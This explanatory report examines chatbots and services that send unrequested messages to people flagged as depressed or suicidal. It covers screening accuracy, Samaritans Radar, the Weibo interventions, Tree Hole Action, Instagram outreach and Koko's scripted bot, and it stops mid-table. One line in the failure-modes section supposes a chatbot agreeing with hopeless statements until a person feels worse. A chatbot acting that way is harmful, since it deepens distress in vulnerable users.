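# Chatbots that contact people judged at risk of depression: design risks and evidence on safety

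## How a chatbot comes to contact someone who may be depressed

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with a person in writing or speech. Most chatbots respond only after someone opens an app and starts typing, but a few write first to people who may be depressed. The chatbot or the service that runs it makes that judgment from a person's posts, a questionnaire, phone data or earlier chats.

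The *2025 Companion Infographic Report* (2026) from SAMHSA, the US government agency for mental health and substance use, defines a major depressive episode as at least two weeks in which someone feels depressed or loses interest in daily activities for most of the day, nearly every day. The person must also have other symptoms, such as trouble with sleep, appetite, energy or concentration. By that definition, 7.4% of American adults, or 19.7 million people, had an episode in 2025.

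Few studies combine a chatbot, a judgement about someone's risk of depression and an unrequested message. Most of the evidence comes from projects that had one or two of these, so it takes care to work out which findings apply when all three are combined.

### From signal to handover

The process starts with a signal, such as a late-night post about feeling worthless or the answers to a clinic questionnaire. The signal can also come from passive sensing, in which a phone records behaviour without the person's input, such as when they stop leaving the house. Software turns the signal into a score, and a score above a threshold chosen by whoever runs the system flags the person as someone who may be depressed or suicidal. A lower threshold flags more people who are depressed, but also more who are not.

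The chatbot then sends a first message, and the wording determines how much the recipient learns about the flag. An opening such as "we noticed you may be struggling" reveals that they have been judged at risk, while a friendly question about their week hides this.

If the person replies, what can happen in the conversation depends on how the chatbot produces its answers. *Conversational Agents in Health Care* (Tudor Car, Dhinagaran and colleagues, 2020) separates rule-based chatbots, which match keywords to prewritten replies, from ones that use machine learning. A rule-based chatbot sends only replies its developers wrote, but it answers an unexpected sentence with a stock line saying it did not understand, which is a poor response to someone disclosing suicidal thoughts. Because a large language model generates its replies freely, it can respond to almost anything, but nobody can read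 all its replies in advance. Either kind of chatbot can produce worsening, the term the following sections use for a conversation that deepens a person's distress over several turns.

The last step is handover, in which the chatbot passes the conversation or an alert to a human such as a counsellor, clinician or emergency contact. Handover only works if someone is available to receive it at any hour.

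### Why write first at all

The argument for having a chatbot make contact first is that many people who could use help never seek it. Using 2025 survey results, SAMHSA (2026) put the number of adults with any mental illness at 54.6 million, of whom 50.9% received treatment during the year. The share may be lower for depression. *Depression Prevalence in Adolescents and Adults* (Brody and Hughes, 2025) reports that only 39.3% of Americans whose questionnaire answers pointed to depression had seen a mental health professional for counselling or therapy in the previous twelve months, though some of the rest may have been taking medication, which the question left out.

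The reasons people give for going without treatment suggest what a message could change. Among people who felt they needed mental health treatment and did not get it, SAMHSA found that 44.9% did not know how or where to find it and 61.4% thought it would cost too much. A free chatbot that writes first could plausibly help with both problems. But the most common reason, given by 72.9%, was the belief that they should have been able to handle things on their own, and 47.7% were not ready to start treatment. It is much less clear that an unexpected message would persuade these people, and it could well irritate them.

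### Three kinds of contact

How people respond to such a message depends partly on what they agreed to beforehand. Cold contact is an unrequested message to someone who has no prior relationship with the sender. Researchers in China, for example, wrote to users of the social network Weibo whose posts suggested suicidal thoughts. Contact within a service is an unrequested message to someone who already uses the app, platform or clinic that sends it. A diary app, for instance, might open a chat after a run of bleak entries. A scheduled prompt is a message the person agreed to receive when signing up. Participants in a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot, accepted such prompts as part of their treatment.

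Assessing someone and messaging them require separate consent. Someone who receives a cold message has agreed to neither. Someone who uses an app has accepted its terms, which may well allow messages but may not clearly cover inferring a mental illness from what the user types. Someone who signed up for daily prompts has agreed to the messages and knows who sends them, but if the service also uses location data to decide when to send one, it needs separate permission for that assessment.

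An inference about someone can reveal more than the material it is based on. *The ethical aspects of integrating sentiment and emotion analysis in chatbots* (2024) relays Skorburg and Friesen's argument that predicting things about patients from the emotions in their clinical notes, without their consent, can violate their privacy by revealing what they had not wanted to disclose. Public posts differ from clinical notes, but software that guesses a diagnosis from them can also reveal something the person did not publish.

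### The PHQ-9, and why depression is not the same as suicidal thinking

Many of these flags come from the PHQ-9, a questionnaire on which people rate how often nine problems, including low mood, poor sleep and tiredness, have bothered them over the past two weeks. Each answer scores from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so totals run from 0 to 27. A total of 10 or more usually counts as a positive screen.

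The cut-off of 10 on the PHQ-9 is a compromise between missing people with depression and flagging people without it. Köse, Petzold and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool*, cite a large meta-analysis in which this cut-off had the best combined accuracy against clinical interviews. It identified 85% of people with major depression and correctly ruled it out in 85% of those without it. However, the best cut-off ranged from 3 to 18, with a median of 10, across the 100 studies covered by *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*. A high score is also not a diagnosis, because other illnesses can disturb sleep and appetite too, and someone has to interview the person to find out the cause.

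The ninth and last item asks about thoughts of being "better off dead" or of hurting oneself, so a positive answer could mean a passing wish not to exist, an urge to self-harm or a plan to die. *Prevalence of suicide risk among a national sample of individuals* uses this item alongside the Columbia scale, a more specific clinical instrument that asks whether someone has had some intention of acting on thoughts of suicide, has worked out the details, or has done anything to prepare. The choice of instrument changes who gets flagged. In a group of people with opioid use disorder, *Elevated rate of suicide risk in individuals with opioid use disorder* reports that the last item flagged 12.4% and a dedicated suicide screen flagged 30.6%.

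Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life, with or without a plan. Recurrent thoughts of death are one possible symptom of a depressive episode, but a person can have an episode without them, and some people think seriously about suicide without having a depressive episode. In the 2025 survey, SAMHSA found serious suicidal thoughts in 5.3% of adults and suicide attempts in 0.9%. A chatbot built to cheer up people with mild depression may therefore reach some who are in danger of suicide, and a system built to detect suicidal people won't identify most people with depression.

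### How often a flag is right

Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of people with depression whom the system flags, so low recall means missed cases. Precision is the share of flagged people who have depression, so low precision means the chatbot messages people who are not depressed. Precision depends heavily on how common depression is among the people screened, because even a small error rate produces many false flags when applied to a very large healthy majority.

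Suppose a service has PHQ-9 scores for all of its 100,000 adult users, 7.4% of whom are depressed, and the cut-off correctly classifies 85% of people with depression and 85% of those without it. The cut-off catches 6,290 of the 7,400 depressed users and misses 1,110. It also wrongly flags 13,890 of the 92,600 others. The service then has 20,180 people to write to, 31% of whom are depressed.

The same calculation gives very different results for other populations. The 7.4% figure includes anyone who had an episode during the year, so fewer people are depressed in any given two-week period; Köse and colleagues' central estimate was around 4%, with wide uncertainty. Borelli, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Detection of Depressive Symptoms in College Students Using Multimodal Passive Sensing Data* that estimates for college students approach 30%.

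| Share of users who are depressed | Depressed, flagged | Depressed, missed | Not depressed, flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3,400 | 600 | 14,400 | 19% |
| 7.4% | 6,290 | 1,110 | 13,890 | 31% |
| 30% | 25,500 | 4,500 | 10,500 | 71% |

The first two rows probably understate the PHQ-9's precision. If it flagged 15% of people without depression, at least 15% of any population would score 10 or more, but Brody and Hughes found that only 13.1% of Americans aged 12 and over did. Köse and colleagues found the same mismatch in earlier survey data and concluded that the questionnaire correctly identifies people without depression more often in the general population than in the studies that tested it. With recall still at 85% and 13.1% of people scoring 10 or more, precision would be roughly 26% if 4% of people are depressed and 48% if 7.4% are. Between about half and three quarters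 of the messages would still go to people who are not depressed.

Suicidal behaviour is rarer than depression, so a larger share of flags would be wrong. If a flag with the same 85% sensitivity and specificity were used to identify the 0.9% of adults who attempted suicide in the past year, about one in twenty of the people flagged would have made an attempt.

Few platforms can get everyone to fill in a form, so developers turn to text and sensors. *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning* (Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) pooled studies that detect depression from speech or writing, and found a recall of 0.76 and a precision of 0.78. Precision would be much lower on a platform, because many of the samples had a far higher share of depressed people than the public does, often half. The pooled balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of healthy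 people correctly cleared, was 0.71. This implies that the software cleared about 66% of healthy people, though the estimate is rough because the pooled figures come from different sets of studies. At those rates, precision would fall to about 0.15 in a population where 7.4% of people are depressed.

One study in the review had a more realistic mix of depressed and non-depressed people. It used emails that 4,070 cancer patients, 127 of them depressed, sent to their care teams. The software found 13% of the depressed patients. The review's table lists the precision (the share of flagged patients who were depressed) as 0.925, but the other numbers in the row give 0.07 or 0.08. The listed figure appears to be a copy of the accuracy figure beside it.

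Social media research also has trouble establishing who was depressed to begin with. *Text-Based Depression Prediction on Social Media Using Machine Learning* (Phiri, Makowa and colleagues, 2025) covers 36 studies, 20 of which either relied on users' own statements ("I was diagnosed with depression") or did not say how they identified depression. Fisher and colleagues excluded studies that relied only on social media, partly because annotators often label people as depressed by reading their posts, and the software then learns to predict those labels from the same posts. Even a careful design can start from an artificial mix of people. *Natural Language Processing for Depression Prediction on Sina Weibo* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used posts from 1,600 people with depression and 1,600 without.

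Wearable devices have the best reported results. *The Performance of Wearable Device–Based Artificial Intelligence in Detecting Depression* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that they detected 89% of people with depression and correctly cleared 93% of healthy people. If 7.4% of the people monitored were depressed, about half the flags would be correct. But 11 of the 16 studies used the same public dataset of 55 people, which is little evidence on which to base monitoring of a whole population. The share correctly cleared fell to 65% when the task was predicting episodes, which is arguably what a chatbot that reaches out early most needs to do. Research on phone sensing has similar weaknesses. *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry* reports that the median study had about 60 people and that only 2% of studies tested their model on outside data.

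This arithmetic also covers only one round of scoring. If a service scores its users every week, each healthy user has a new chance of crossing the threshold each time.

### What can go wrong, step by step

Software can mistake song lyrics and dark jokes for despair, and *The ethical aspects of integrating sentiment and emotion analysis in chatbots* notes that developers usually train emotion-detection models on text that represents people with mental illness poorly. A low threshold for flagging users floods the service with false flags, while a high one misses people who needed a message. The first message can frighten someone who didn't know they were being monitored, tell a healthy person that they have been flagged as ill, or appear on a screen that a parent or partner is reading. In conversation, the chatbot can misread a mood, miss a hint of suicide, or agree with hopeless statements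 until the person feels worse. Handover to a human can fail because there are too few staff. If one in twenty of those 20,180 flagged users needed a human, staff would have about 1,000 conversations to handle. When software misses a suicide risk, it is often unclear whether the developer, the platform or the clinic is responsible.

### Why chatbots that people start themselves do not settle the matter

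Some evidence on chatbots that people seek out is encouraging. *Perla* (Arrabales, 2020) cites a randomised trial in which Woebot, a therapy chatbot, reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety. The same conversation may not work as well when the chatbot starts it.

Arrabales's own study gives a good reason for doubt. Perla, a Spanish-speaking chatbot, asks the PHQ-9 questions in conversation and flags people who score above a cut-off, but in this study it contacted no one unasked. Arrabales announced it on social media, where the post drew 11,266 views, and 276 people (about 2.5%) chose to talk to it. Among the 108 who also filled in the written questionnaire, Perla flagged 96% of those the questionnaire put above the cut-off and cleared 90% of those below it. These figures measure agreement with the questionnaire, not with a clinician's diagnosis. Perla put 28.7% above the cut-off. Arrabales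 attributes this high rate to the pandemic, which may explain part of it, but people who answer an advertisement for a chatbot that "helps diagnose depression" are also more likely than most to suspect they have it.

Those volunteers belong near the bottom row of the table. People whom a platform flags and messages would mostly come from the rows above it, where most recipients are not depressed and many of those who are think they should cope alone. Recipients have not chosen when to be contacted, and they may not trust the sender. Trials of chatbots that people choose to start using cannot measure how an unexpected message affects someone who reads it, feels watched and never replies. Measuring this effect requires following everyone flagged, whether or not they reply, and comparing them with similar people who got no message.

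## Messages to people found on social media: Samaritans Radar and the Weibo project

Two projects in the 2010s searched public posts for people in distress without asking their permission. Samaritans Radar, a British web app, emailed people when someone they followed posted a worrying tweet. On Weibo, a Chinese network similar to Twitter, a research team in Beijing wrote directly to the people whose posts were flagged. Radar sent nothing to the people it flagged, so only the Weibo team made cold contact. Both projects used software to flag people, but neither used a chatbot, so any conversation that followed was with a human.

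### How Radar worked

Samaritans is a suicide prevention charity whose volunteers answer calls and emails from people in the UK and Ireland. It usually waits for people to get in touch. Responsible Data's *Mental health-related alerts from Twitter* traces the charity's Radar app to cases in which people had tweeted about suicide, received no reply and then taken their own lives. The digital agency Jam built the app, which went live on 29 October 2014.

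Anyone on Twitter could sign up for Samaritans Radar. The software checked the public tweets of everyone a subscriber followed for phrases on a list, which included "hate myself", "help me" and "tired of being alone", according to the BBC's *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app*. When a phrase matched, the subscriber received an email saying that someone they followed might be going through a tough time. The email included a link to the tweet and a question about whether it worried them. Subscribers who answered yes were directed to advice on offering support. They decided whether to write to the tweet's author and what to say.

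Each new subscriber added everyone they followed to the accounts Radar monitored. Engadget's *Why Samaritans' app to spot depressed tweets does more harm than good* (2014) reported that Radar had 3,000 subscribers on 2 November and monitored more than 1.64 million accounts, or roughly 550 per subscriber.

There was little evidence that a flagged tweet meant its author was at risk. In its launch announcement, Samaritans cited a 2013 study that found an association between the rate of at-risk tweets and the actual suicide rate. Such an association can hold across populations and still be nearly useless for judging whether one person who tweets "hate myself" is in danger. Digiday (2014), citing the technology news site The Register, reported that only 4% of the flagged tweets were genuine. The figure is second-hand and "genuine" is ambiguous, but it is the only estimate of Radar's precision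 in use.

### Why people objected

Much of the opposition came from people with mental health problems, the group Radar was meant to help. They had not been notified and had not consented. The charity's website assured subscribers that the people they followed would not find out.

Samaritans answered that subscribers could already see these tweets, and that Radar only gave them a second chance to notice. Responsible Data explains that this didn't satisfy people because someone with few followers who tweets at three in the morning can reasonably expect almost nobody to read the tweet. Radar sent that tweet to a subscriber's inbox with a warning attached. A former Samaritans volunteer asked how likely people would be to tweet about their mental health if some of their followers got an alert every time. If they stopped, they would lose the support those tweets had brought. Nobody measured whether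 this happened, and Radar's nine days of operation would have been too short to find out.

A petition against Radar argued that it gave stalkers and bullies a chance to step up their abuse when their targets were "especially down". Any follower could subscribe, and the software could not distinguish a worried sister from an abusive former partner, so both would get the same email.

Samaritans had set up a whitelist to exempt organisations that often tweeted the trigger phrases, and after complaints it let individuals join too. But people had to know about Radar and message the charity to ask for an exemption, which is a lot to expect of someone who is already struggling.

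*Developing a Suicide Prevention Social Media Campaign With Young People* reports that young people who helped to design suicide prevention material wanted AI that could detect distress and alert people they had named beforehand. With Radar, followers decided for themselves whether to receive alerts about someone.

### The data-protection dispute

On 4 November Samaritans issued a statement defending Radar as lawful. *Samaritans cannot deny being data controller for #samaritansradar* (2014), a post on the information law blog Information Rights and Wrongs, quotes the charity's three reasons. Samaritans believed that it was not the "data controller", the party that decides why and how personal data are used and so carries the main legal duties. It also said that all the tweets were public, and that if it was a controller, exemptions were likely to apply because "vital interests" were at stake.

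The blog's author thought all of this was wrong. In May 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union had ruled that Google controls the personal data its search engine collects and organises. Samaritans seemed to have at least as much control, since it had launched the app under its own name and ran a whitelist, which required some say over the data. The vital-interests exemption covers life-or-death cases, such as giving a hospital the medical history of someone hurt in a road accident, and applies only when the processing is necessary and consent is impossible or unreasonable to obtain. Radar flagged many people who were in no danger, and the charity could have built an opt-in version. Although the tweets were public, the author argued that Radar passed on more than a tweet, because it added a judgement that the tweet might be a call for help.

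Samaritans suspended Radar on 7 November, before the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, had reached a view. The regulator wrote to the charity on 19 December, and Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015) prints the letter in full. The regulator concluded that Samaritans was a data controller and that Radar was "unlikely to be compliant" with the Data Protection Act. It noted that the charity had stored the flagged tweets, the Twitter IDs of subscribers and the people they followed, and a count of how often each person followed had been flagged as apparently struggling.

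The regulator also rejected the argument that the tweets were public. An organisation that collects public information must still handle it fairly, and people would not expect a phrase in a tweet to trigger an email from a suicide charity. Such an email "carries a lot of weight", especially when the person was never in distress. The regulator doubted that a system with only a 4% success rate could be fair at all. Samaritans had tested the app on many people, but most of them had some connection to the project and many were keen to see it succeed. The charity had not carried out a full privacy impact assessment.

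According to the same letter, nobody had complained of actual damage or distress in the days Radar was running. The case is therefore strong evidence that people object to this kind of monitoring, but very weak evidence about whether it harms or helps them.

On 14 November the charity apologised for any stress it had caused, and it closed the app permanently on 10 March 2015. Samaritans reports that it deleted all the associated data. Deleting the data was right for the people in the records, but it made it impossible to check how many of the flags were correct.

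### Designing a message for Weibo

The Weibo project traces back to March 2012, when a student with the username Zoufan took her own life. Her last post became a place where other people wrote about their own despair, and by July 2018 it had more than 1.3 million comments. Chinese users call such a page a "tree hole", after stories in which people whisper their secrets into a hollow tree.

Before sending offers of counselling at scale, the researchers studied what a message should look like. For *Designing Microblog Direct Messages to Engage Social Media Users With Suicide Ideation*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2017) first held two group interviews with 17 people who had recently had suicidal thoughts. All 17 said they would be more wary of a message from a stranger. They wanted to know who ran the account and what it was for, and found the team's account name, Psychological Map, unclear.

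Six psychology graduate students then read 65,352 comments on Zoufan's last post and judged 8,833 of them suicidal. The team invited the 4,222 people who had written those comments to fill in a survey, and 725 (17%) did. Of these, 570 (78.6%) were not opposed to online suicide intervention. This is a weak measure of support, and those 570 are only 13.5% of the people invited. The 83% who didn't respond may have disliked the idea, missed the message or ignored it, and the survey data can't be used to distinguish these reasons.

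The survey also tested two explanations of how the sender had found the person. In one, the sender wrote that "we" had read the person's public posts, and in the other, that an online system had searched for keywords. A quarter of the men preferred the automated version, compared with 16% of the women. Tan and colleagues suggest that men may be more comfortable with help from a computer, but only 87 men answered. Both versions also told recipients that they seemed to be "even considering suicide", so the survey doesn't show which explanation people would prefer in a message without that statement.

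### What the classifier could and could not show

For the main study in *Proactive Suicide Prevention Online (PSPO)*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019) replaced the human readers with software. Five psychology postgraduates labelled 27,007 comments from April 2017 and found suicidal thoughts or behaviour in 10.3% of them. Most of these expressed a wish to die without a plan, and 134 suggested a recent or imminent attempt. The team trained a classifier on labelled comments, using word sequences, a list of suicide-related terms and features linked to personality and depression. The classifier gave only a yes or no, so it could not rank cases by urgency.

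In testing, the best version had a precision and recall of 0.85 each and an accuracy of 0.86, though the abstract gives a different set of figures, with a recall of 0.78. The first set implies that about 47% of the test comments were suicidal, which is an unusual mix. If *p* is the share of suicidal comments, a recall of 0.85 means the classifier missed 0.15*p*. Because precision equaled recall, it wrongly flagged the same number of harmless comments, so its errors came to 0.30*p*. An accuracy of 0.86 means that errors made up 0.14 of the total, so *p* is about 0.47.

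That is more than four times the share the annotators found on the page. It doesn't match the described training data either, since 2,786 suicidal comments and 10,000 others would give 22%. The team may have reused the 8,833 suicidal comments from the 2017 study, which would give almost exactly 47% when combined with 10,000 others.

Such a mix inflates precision. In the test, the classifier wrongly flagged about 13% of harmless comments. At that rate, on a page where 10.3% of comments are suicidal, only about 43% of its flags would be right, and it would flag around a fifth of all comments. But over the following year it flagged 6.4% of comments (24,727 of 387,823), so it evidently behaved quite differently on live comments. If about 10% of comments were still suicidal, the classifier missed more than a third of them even if all its flags were right. Without a hand-checked sample of the live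 flags, nobody knows their precision. The Chinese government has repeated a newspaper's claim of 92.2% accuracy, which is higher than anything in the study.

### Who answered

Between July 2017 and July 2018 the team sent those 24,727 messages to 12,486 people, about two each. The software only chose who received them. The message was a fixed text that introduced the project, offered sympathy and general advice, listed hospitals and hotlines, linked to a questionnaire, and said that a counsellor was available if the person wrote back.

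| Outcome | People | Share of those messaged |
|---|---|---|
| Received at least one message | 12,486 | 100% |
| Responded in any way | 5,542 | 44% |
| Completed the questionnaire | 4,318 | 35% |
| Gave a valid questionnaire | 1,403 | 11% |
| Rated the contact acceptable | 968 | 8% |
| Wrote back to a counsellor | 2,321 | 19% |

A response rate of 44% is high for a message from a stranger. The people who gave valid answers had a mean PHQ-9 score of 17.40, far above the usual cut-off of 10, and 89.73% reported thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. Half had at least a vague plan for suicide, and 39% had attempted suicide before. About two thirds had never had any psychological treatment, and 52% had not sought help from anyone, including friends and family. The best argument for the project is that a service that waits for people to call would probably have missed many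 of these people.

The 89.73% is weak evidence that the classifier worked, although Liu and colleagues treat it as confirmation and compare it with a rate of 3.9% in the general Chinese population. The team found these people in the comments under a suicide note, where even random messages would reach far more suicidal people than messages to the public would. People flagged by mistake also had little reason to complete a questionnaire about suicide, and the 1,259 people who reported suicidal thoughts are only 10% of those messaged. The study therefore can't support the claim that the project helped "only those in need, without disturbing others".

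The acceptability figure has a similar weakness. The study reports that 69% of participants found the contact acceptable, which is 968 of the 1,403 with valid answers but under 8% of everyone messaged. "Acceptable" meant a rating of 4 or more out of 7, so it included people who chose the midpoint. The average rating was 4.35, and 435 people gave a rating of 3 or lower. The figure leaves out the 6,944 people who never responded, who are the most likely to have found the message alarming or intrusive.

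The sample was also narrow in gender and age. Women made up 84% of it, and the average age was under 22. *Mediation Effect of Suicide-Related Social Media Use Behaviors*, a later study that recruited from a single Weibo blogging page, warns that its participants may have had more suicidal thoughts than other suicidal users and may have influenced one another through their comments.

### Whether the messages helped

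The team had hoped to repeat the PHQ-9 a month later, but too few people completed the survey. Instead it compared the words people used on Weibo in the month before and the month after they talked to a counsellor. Among 2,031 people, words about death fell from 0.37% to 0.31% of everything they wrote. Words about the future showed a statistically significant rise, but both figures round to 0.34%.

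The result is very hard to interpret because there was no control group. The software selected people when they were writing about suicide. Many would have written about it less a month later anyway, because moods vary and a very bad week tends to be followed by a better one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this effect, known as regression to the mean, could explain their result. People might also have written less about death because they had learned that strangers were reading, which is the self-censorship that Radar's critics feared.

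The study also argues that the messages prompted more people to seek help than traditional methods do, citing earlier research in which 14.4% of college students with mental health problems had sought professional help. The two rates are not comparable, because replying to a message or filling in a linked form is a much smaller step than seeing a professional. It is unknown how many of the 12,486 people went on to see a doctor or therapist.

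### The people behind the account

Twelve counsellors answered the replies. They were certified and had dealt with suicidal people before, but their average age was 23, and their training for this work lasted three hours. It covered problem-solving therapy, in which the counsellor helps someone define a problem, compare possible solutions and choose a practical plan. The main aim was to persuade people to seek professional care. Psychiatrists and senior counsellors supervised the twelve once a month, and between sessions they could discuss difficult conversations in a group chat.

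About 234 people a month talked to the counsellors, or roughly 20 per counsellor. Most people replied no more than ten times and stopped within five days, but 54 sent more than a hundred replies each. Supervision was monthly, which is slow when a conversation can turn dangerous in an evening. Eighty-nine people said in the questionnaire that they had a specific plan to kill themselves. Liu and colleagues do not report what happened to these people, but they do say that the project needed more standardised emergency procedures.

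*Using AI to offer a new beginning* (Li, 2020), a newspaper feature, reports that by April 2019 the computer had messaged some 30,000 people, 3,733 of whom had communicated with the volunteers. About 77% showed a positive attitude and 10% replied negatively. If the 10% refers to those 3,733, around 370 people reacted badly, and it would be useful to know what they said. Li also describes two details that the study leaves out. Team members made the final decision on whether to send a message, and anyone who didn't reply could get up to five automatic messages. Someone who was upset by the first message and didn't reply could therefore have received more.

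### When volunteers contact family and the police

A second group has worked from the same page with far more people and far more intrusive methods. Huang Zhisheng, an AI researcher in Amsterdam, founded the group, which *A Suicide Monitoring and Crisis Intervention Strategy Based on Knowledge Graph Technology* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2021) calls Tree Hole Action. Its software rates comments from 0 to 10 according to how definite a suicide plan seems and how soon it might happen. Each day it sends a list of comments rated 6 or above to a volunteer group chat. Volunteers write privately to the people who posted them. At level 8 and above, they also use online information to try to trace the person's family and friends and warn them.

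Messaging people found on social media can save someone. Sixth Tone's *Keeping an Ear Open to Weibo's Suicidal Whispers* describes a 21-year-old who told volunteers he had taken an overdose. Because he had already given them some personal details, they could alert the police, who got him to hospital.

In another case, the software flagged a woman who had written that she would kill herself after her birthday. Zhou Zihan, a psychological consultant who volunteered for the group, stayed in touch with her and learned her surname and address. When the woman resigned from her job the day after her birthday, Zhou wanted to tell the police. Another volunteer objected that the woman wasn't in danger and that they had already disturbed her too much. Zhou asked the police to check on her discreetly, but they told all her former colleagues about her depression, and the other volunteer quit. Zhou later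 talked to a local officer about how to approach suicidal people. The next time the woman was in trouble, the police sent a female member of staff to speak with her, and she did not kill herself. Zhou told Sixth Tone that she would still report the case.

Yang and colleagues report that the group "prevented 3,629 potential suicides" between July 2018 and December 2020. That total is based on the volunteers' own quarterly reports. In 1,969 of the cases, a volunteer exchanged several messages with someone and judged that their suicidal mood had eased, which is a good outcome but does not prove that the person would otherwise have died. In some of the other cases, volunteers contacted family or police. There was no comparison group and no later check on who survived, so the number of deaths prevented could be anywhere from a handful to hundreds or more.

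The volunteers' reports may also count some people more than once, because each member of a rescue team filled in a separate form. The software identified 3,236 high-risk users between November 2018 and May 2020, but the reports add up to 9,470 people over a period only two months longer. In the reports, 45% of the contacts got no reply.

The work also takes a lot of labour. Tree Hole Action had 389 volunteers when Yang and colleagues wrote, and they had to pass two stages of training, including 20 sessions on suicide prevention. According to SHINE's *Tree Hollow*, the group later grew to more than 900, but each rescue needs five or six people and the team could help only about a tenth of those the software flagged. SHINE also reports the death of a girl who volunteers thought had given up the idea of suicide. One volunteer told Sixth Tone that he sometimes slept only three or four hours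 a night because he worried about the people he was trying to help.

### Counsellors on Instagram

In New Zealand, the nonprofit Live For Tomorrow had counsellors make the first contact. *Exploring Counselor Practices and Risk Assessment in a Proactive Digital Intervention* (Peart, Hetrick and colleagues, 2023) describes how software searched Instagram for hashtags such as #depressed and #suicidal, and a paid or volunteer counsellor then wrote to the person who had posted. One opening message read, "Hey, I was wondering if you wanted to chat?" and added that things looked tough for the person. This wording is gentler than the Weibo project's and lets people guess why the counsellor is writing without telling them they seem suicidal.

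The messages arrived on average less than 11 minutes after the post. In the year to February 2020, counsellors responded to 4,457 posts and got 2,105 replies (47%). Peart and colleagues count 1,159 cases (26%) in which the young person engaged. *Online Crisis Intervention*, by the organisation's partner Zeal, argues that it is unrealistic to expect young people to ask for help in a crisis when so many are already expressing that crisis online. The reply rate gives this some support, though again more than half of the posts got no reply.

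Peart and colleagues analysed 35 conversations with people aged 13 to 25. The counsellors asked permission before raising suicide, then asked about intent, plans and access to means. One young person hesitated to discuss their mental state with a stranger but came to welcome it. The day after the chat, another told their mother how they felt and wrote back to say she had helped a lot. *I don't have to be alone anymore*, a thesis on the same service, finds that young people took the contact as a sign that someone cared and would listen.

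The 35 conversations had all gone well enough for the young person to return for a second chat and give feedback. Live For Tomorrow's staff collected that feedback and selected the transcripts, and the study discloses that Peart had previously worked there as a counsellor and supervisor. The conversations illustrate what good contact can look like but can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

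Instagram also gave the counsellors no way to find out who or where anyone was. Young people valued this anonymity, and some disclosed things they were afraid to tell a professional in person. When one young person asked a counsellor not to tell anyone, the counsellor replied that there wasn't really anyone to tell. The young person then said that they had attempted suicide before and weren't sure whether they would again. Tree Hole volunteers might then have tried to trace the family. The counsellor could only keep talking and suggest other services, so a handover would happen only if the young person contacted one.

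### From counsellors to chatbots

In 2017 Tan and colleagues suggested that a chatbot could replace the fixed Weibo message. Two of the researchers behind that project, Xiaoqian Liu and Tingshao Zhu, have since helped to build a counselling chatbot that runs on a large language model. *Self-help AI psychological counseling system based on large language models* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-week randomised trial in which people who used the chatbot had less depression, anxiety and loneliness than a control group. A week later, only the improvement in anxiety remained. The chatbot is a self-help tool, and the trial did not test the effect of having it send the first message to someone who had just commented under Zoufan's last post.

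## Koko: an automated chat offered to people whose posts signalled a crisis

In the summer of 2017, Koko was already testing something close to the chatbot the Weibo researchers had in mind. Koko is a free peer-support service that began as a company and later became a nonprofit. People describe a stressful situation through messaging apps such as Facebook Messenger, and other users suggest less bleak ways of looking at it. No clinicians take part. Users are anonymous, but the average age in a 2017 survey of 496 of them was 18.

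Koko's trials are unusually relevant because they include a flag, a chatbot and unrequested contact. The flag was for a crisis rather than for depression, and it covered suicidal thoughts, self-harm and abuse by another person. The chatbot, KokoBot, followed a script, and people answered mostly by tapping buttons. In the first trial, the contact took place within a service that everyone had already signed up to.

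### How the exchange worked

*Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) reports the first trial, which tested whether a short automated exchange could persuade more people to use a crisis service. Robert Morris co-founded Koko, and the other two were psychologists at Harvard. Many people who know about a helpline don't contact it. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 3,800 people a month take an anonymous test for suicidal thoughts on the Dutch helpline's website. About 70% score high, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline.

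Koko ran a classifier on each post as soon as a user submitted it, to detect whether someone might be at risk of serious, imminent physical harm. If the classifier's confidence score was above 0.95, Koko accepted the result. Otherwise, three trained moderators reviewed the post, which took them 77 seconds on average.

On a test set of about 10,000 posts labelled by trained people, the classifier flagged 64% of the crisis posts and 2% of the others, and 90% of the posts it flagged were crisis posts. These figures imply that roughly 15% to 22% of the test posts signalled a crisis. Such posts were probably rarer in the trial, where the system flagged only 5.4% of the people who posted. If everyone in the trial had posted once and the error rates were the same, about 65% of the flagged posts would have been crisis posts, before any corrections by the moderators.

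The bot messaged flagged users immediately and let them say if there had been a mistake. About two thirds confirmed that they were in a crisis, 18% said they weren't, and 17% said they had been writing about someone else. Asking users to confirm is a safeguard that is easy to add, and the fixed Weibo message didn't include it.

People who reported a serious concern then answered questions about suicidal thoughts, plans and past attempts. As soon as an answer indicated high risk, the bot stopped asking questions and showed a list of crisis services chosen for the user's country and problem. Everyone who was flagged received a list, including those who had said the flag was wrong. The control group then went back to using Koko as usual.

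The bot asked the treatment group how likely they were to try the services. The 21.8% who chose "very likely" carried on without further questions. The others saw a menu of common reasons for not getting in touch, and the bot answered each reason in two or three sentences. Someone worried about the police, for example, could read that fewer than 1% of calls to crisis lines lead to an emergency visit. The most common reasons were "I just want to chat" (53.1%), not wanting the police called (42.5%) and having thoughts that felt too intense (30.7%).

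The menu had no option for users who said they weren't really in danger and could handle things themselves, although this was the reason given in 13% of the 245 earlier explanations that Koko's raters sorted. The researchers reasoned that a bot couldn't know whether this was mistaken, and that contradicting people might put them off. That was sensible, but it meant the chat didn't address the belief that SAMHSA found to be the most common among people who went without treatment.

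### What the 23% rise means

Koko randomised all 39,450 people who signed up between 10 August and 20 September 2017, because its existing tool for testing new features assigned people to groups when they created an account. Of these, 29,304 posted something, and the system flagged only 1,580. Five hours after the exchange, Koko sent a notification with follow-up questions, including whether people had tried any of the services. The 652 who responded typically did so about 11 hours after seeing the list.

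| | Automated exchange | Ordinary referral |
|---|---|---|
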